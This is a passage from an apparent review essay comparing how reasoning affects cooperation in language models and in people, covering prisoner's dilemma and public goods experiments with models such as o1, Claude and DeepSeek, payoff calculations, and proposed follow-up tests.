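A model close to the dividing line between cooperating and not cooperating can switch almost completely, while one far from it hardly changes, as happened with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The drop in one model's cooperation is therefore a poor measure of how strongly reasoning influences it. To learn whether reasoning generally reduces cooperation, researchers need to test many different models, just as they need to test many different people.

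The treatments also differ in strength. A person with 10 seconds to choose can still think, while turning on a model's thinking mode can add thousands of words of reasoning.

### Control over reasoning

In the 21-laboratory replication, about two thirds of the people under time pressure missed the deadline, and excluding them left a group that differed from the group that had to wait. Li and Shirado regard tighter control as an advantage of using models. Researchers set a model's thinking mode directly, so they can compare runs with it on and off without having to exclude any for noncompliance.

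In the GPT-4o experiment, the researchers discarded runs with the wrong number of steps. If those runs tended to end in different choices from the ones they kept, the results have a mild form of the same selection bias. This is unlikely to explain a fall from 96% to 33%, but reporting the discarded runs would show whether it does.

Controlling the length of a model's chain of thought also isn't the same as controlling how much a problem makes it deliberate. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested DeepSeek's reasoning model on sentences that people find hard to process. The model wrote longer chains for these than for ordinary sentences, which resembles the extra effort people make. But its chains for the ordinary sentences were often about 1,000 tokens long, and some were about 3,000. The researchers saw good reason to doubt any deeper similarity to human thought.

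### Cooperation that pays

Under the social heuristics hypothesis, deliberation should reduce pure cooperation but preserve cooperation that is in a player's own interest. Most of the human experiments test the effect on pure cooperation, using games that people know they will play only once. Li and Shirado's single-round prompts for language models left future interaction uncertain, so they do not test this effect cleanly.

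In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) told models the exact chance of another round. They copied a prisoner's dilemma that the economist Pedro Dal Bó had run with people. Each player earned 65 points if both cooperated and 35 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 100 and the other 10.

| Cooperation rate | No further round | 50% chance of another | 75% chance of another |
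|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9.2% | 27.4% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 48.4% | 36.6% |
| o1 | 3.1% | 9.0% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.1% | 22.7% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 62.5% | 65.2% | 65.9% |

With a 75% chance of another round and a partner who never forgives a defection, always cooperating earns 65 × 4 = 260 points on average, and always defecting earns 100 + 35 × 3 = 205. The two strategies earn the same when the chance of another round is 35/65, or about 54%. People cooperated more when another round was more likely, as players who understand their own interest might. The three reasoning models hardly responded to that chance. OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models defected almost every time, while Claude 3.7 cooperated in about two thirds of rounds, even when there could be no further round.

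Defecting may still have earned o1 and R1 more points than cooperating. Each session mixed copies of all six models. Claude 3.5 cooperated almost every time, although some of its partners almost never did, so it can rarely have retaliated. Defecting against a partner that keeps cooperating earns 100 points a round instead of 65. Zheng and colleagues also asked every model to explain its choices, so the results for GPT-4o and V3 don't show what models do without reasoning.

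The wording affected some models more than the incentives did. When Zheng and colleagues described the one-round game as having a fixed length rather than a zero chance of continuing, cooperation fell from 100% to 37.5% in Claude 3.5 and from 62.5% to 25% in Claude 3.7. People cooperated about 10% of the time under either description.

### Why groups of o1 failed to cooperate

Li and Shirado's ten-round game is harder to reconcile with the claim that models mirror people. Cooperating could increase players' earnings in that game, yet all-o1 groups cooperated only about 20% of the time and earned much less than groups of GPT-4o.

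One defence of o1 is that it didn't know how long the game would last. If the other three players give until somebody keeps, and never give again after that, always giving earns 200 points a round. Keeping earns 250 points once and 100 in each later round. With a chance δ of another round, giving is at least as good when

200 ≥ 250(1 − δ) + 100δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3

In the first round, o1 might have thought another round less likely than that. But after each round the prompt said that the same group would play again, so by the middle of the game a low estimate would have been hard to justify. Other models have cooperated without knowing when a game would end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% in a 15-round prisoner's dilemma with a hidden length. Players could also send each other messages,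 which may have raised cooperation.

A better defence is that no single o1 player could create cooperation alone. If the others are going to keep their points regardless, a player who gives loses 50 points and achieves nothing. Everyone keeping is therefore also a stable outcome among selfish players. Trying to change it would have risked only 50 points, though. Moving from about 119 points a round to 200 would gain a player about 405 points over five rounds, so trying is worthwhile if the chance of success is above roughly one in eight. By this measure the o1 groups did fail strategically, although no player had to make an obvious error in any one round.

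The hypothesis does not predict such a failure in people who deliberate. Its defenders could reply that deliberation only helps players pursue their interest as they see it, and that o1 predicted the others would keep rather than contribute. Even so, the groups of models didn't behave like human groups. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that people in repeated public goods games usually start out fairly cooperative and contribute less over time. Contributions were low throughout in groups of o1 and high throughout in groups of GPT-4o.

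Written reasoning doesn't always undermine beneficial cooperation. By the researchers' count, models that wrote out their reasoning in Liu and colleagues' long repeated games kept cooperating at least 95% of the time in 10 of 28 combinations of model and game, even as they were shown more earlier rounds. In the other 18, longer histories reduced cooperation. For example, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when shown two earlier rounds and in 20.6% when shown 80.

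Liu, Du and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They had models make a single choice in a public goods game and told them either that the round was the last or that another was 99% likely. In one experiment the models only chose. In another they gave a reason first, and the researchers either showed or hid records of earlier rounds. The table shows how much more often the models contributed when another round was likely. The figures for hidden records are calculated from the reported averages.

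| | Fine-tuned on example replies | Further trained on preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Choice only | +2.5 points | −3.9 points |
| Reason first, records shown | +6.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Reason first, records hidden | +6.7 points | +16.8 points |

This looks more like the human hypothesis than the o1 results do. When the models gave no written reasons, they treated the last round much like any other, as someone acting from habit would, but when they gave reasons, they contributed more if contributing could benefit them. However, the two experiments also used different records and payoffs, and results varied widely between model families. Even without written reasons, models sometimes responded to the prospect of future rounds. In a game about sharing a limited resource, they showed restraint 59% of the time when another round was likely and 44% when it wasn't. Running the same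 game with and without written reasons, and changing nothing else, would give a clearer answer.

### Whether a direct answer is an intuition

Some researchers think the analogy with human intuition holds at a general level. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) says that direct and step-by-step answers arguably parallel the two kinds of human thinking, and notes that the early model GPT-3 often gave the same tempting wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem that people give.

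*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes human thought in terms of language models. It treats intuition as an immediate or short continuation and deliberation as a long chain of thought. In this account, deliberation is a learned habit rather than the work of a separate system. This agrees with recent revisions of dual-process theory, including those by Wim De Neys. His two-response experiments found that most people's final choices match their first ones.

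The models' results may have a simpler explanation that doesn't depend on a comparison with people. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) suggests that intermediate steps may help because each one makes the correct answer a more probable continuation of the text. In a cooperation game, once a model has written that keeping its points earns 50 more, "keep" may similarly become the more likely next word, even if the model had no impulse to overcome.

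The social heuristics hypothesis applies only if players' quick answers come from a habit of cooperating, which they acquired because cooperation benefited them and which they carry into situations where it doesn't. Li and Shirado cite research showing that people who give in one cooperation game tend to give in others. Direct answers from models are often less consistent. For example, DeepSeek's V3 gave away almost half its points in the dictator game but cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas.

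People also have a reason to rely on habit, because thinking takes effort. In Bear and Rand's evolutionary model, agents think only when it takes little enough effort. In the language model experiments, by contrast, the researchers decide whether the model reasons.

Peysakhovich and Rand's training experiment could be adapted to test whether models have a real habit of cooperating. Researchers would train one copy of a model in games where cooperating earns more and another in games where it doesn't, then give both the same anonymous one-shot games. If the hypothesis applies to models too, the first copy should give more than the second when both answer without reasoning, and reasoning should shrink the difference.

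### Whether models have learned the pattern from published studies

Rand, Greene and Nowak published their paper more than a decade before companies trained these models, so the training text very probably included the paper or discussions of it, along with many textbook analyses of the prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in that game and suspected this was because the game is simple or appears often in the training text.

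Li and Shirado didn't announce that their ten-round game would repeat, partly to stop models from relying on published research. But a model could still have learned that people who think carefully give less. It might then imitate a calculating person's reasoning when asked to reason step by step, and choose accordingly.

No study discussed here measures how much this matters. The published record also includes failed replications, and a model would have to apply findings about people to its own answers. Researchers could test the idea by fine-tuning one copy of a model on invented articles reporting that deliberation makes people selfish, and another on invented articles reporting that it makes them generous. If reasoning then affected the two copies differently, published claims could be shaping the behaviour that researchers are trying to discover.

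Even if its training text included none of these studies, a model would have learned from human writing about trust, greed and calculation. Its behaviour could resemble the human pattern because people often describe themselves that way, accurately or not.

### What each can say about the other

How much the machine results should change anyone's view of people depends on whether they would have looked different if the human hypothesis were false. Suppose there is an 80% chance that reasoning makes models less cooperative if deliberation does the same to people, and a 70% chance if it doesn't. Someone who starts out undecided about people should then move only from 50% to

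0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 53%

These numbers are invented, but the two chances are probably close, because textbook game theory and the models' training could produce the effect without any human habit of cooperating. Running more copies of the same model would make the machine result more precise, but it wouldn't make that result better evidence about people.

Experiments with models can still help researchers decide what to test in people. Stating the player's goal or the chance of another round can change a model's choices considerably, and researchers could vary both in human experiments, along with how much time people have to decide. Results from models can also show that a pattern doesn't require a particular cause. If reasoning lowers cooperation in a system that has never had a partner return a favour, a similar drop in people would not by itself prove that they had learned to cooperate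 from such favours.

The human results can't be used to predict what a given model will do. Qwen3-30B showed a large drop in cooperation even though the average effect in people is near zero, and a firm effect in people wouldn't have shown that Claude shares it. The methods transfer better than the findings, since the games that Recalde and colleagues used to separate mistakes from generosity in people could also test whether a model's direct answer is generous or simply ignores the payoffs.
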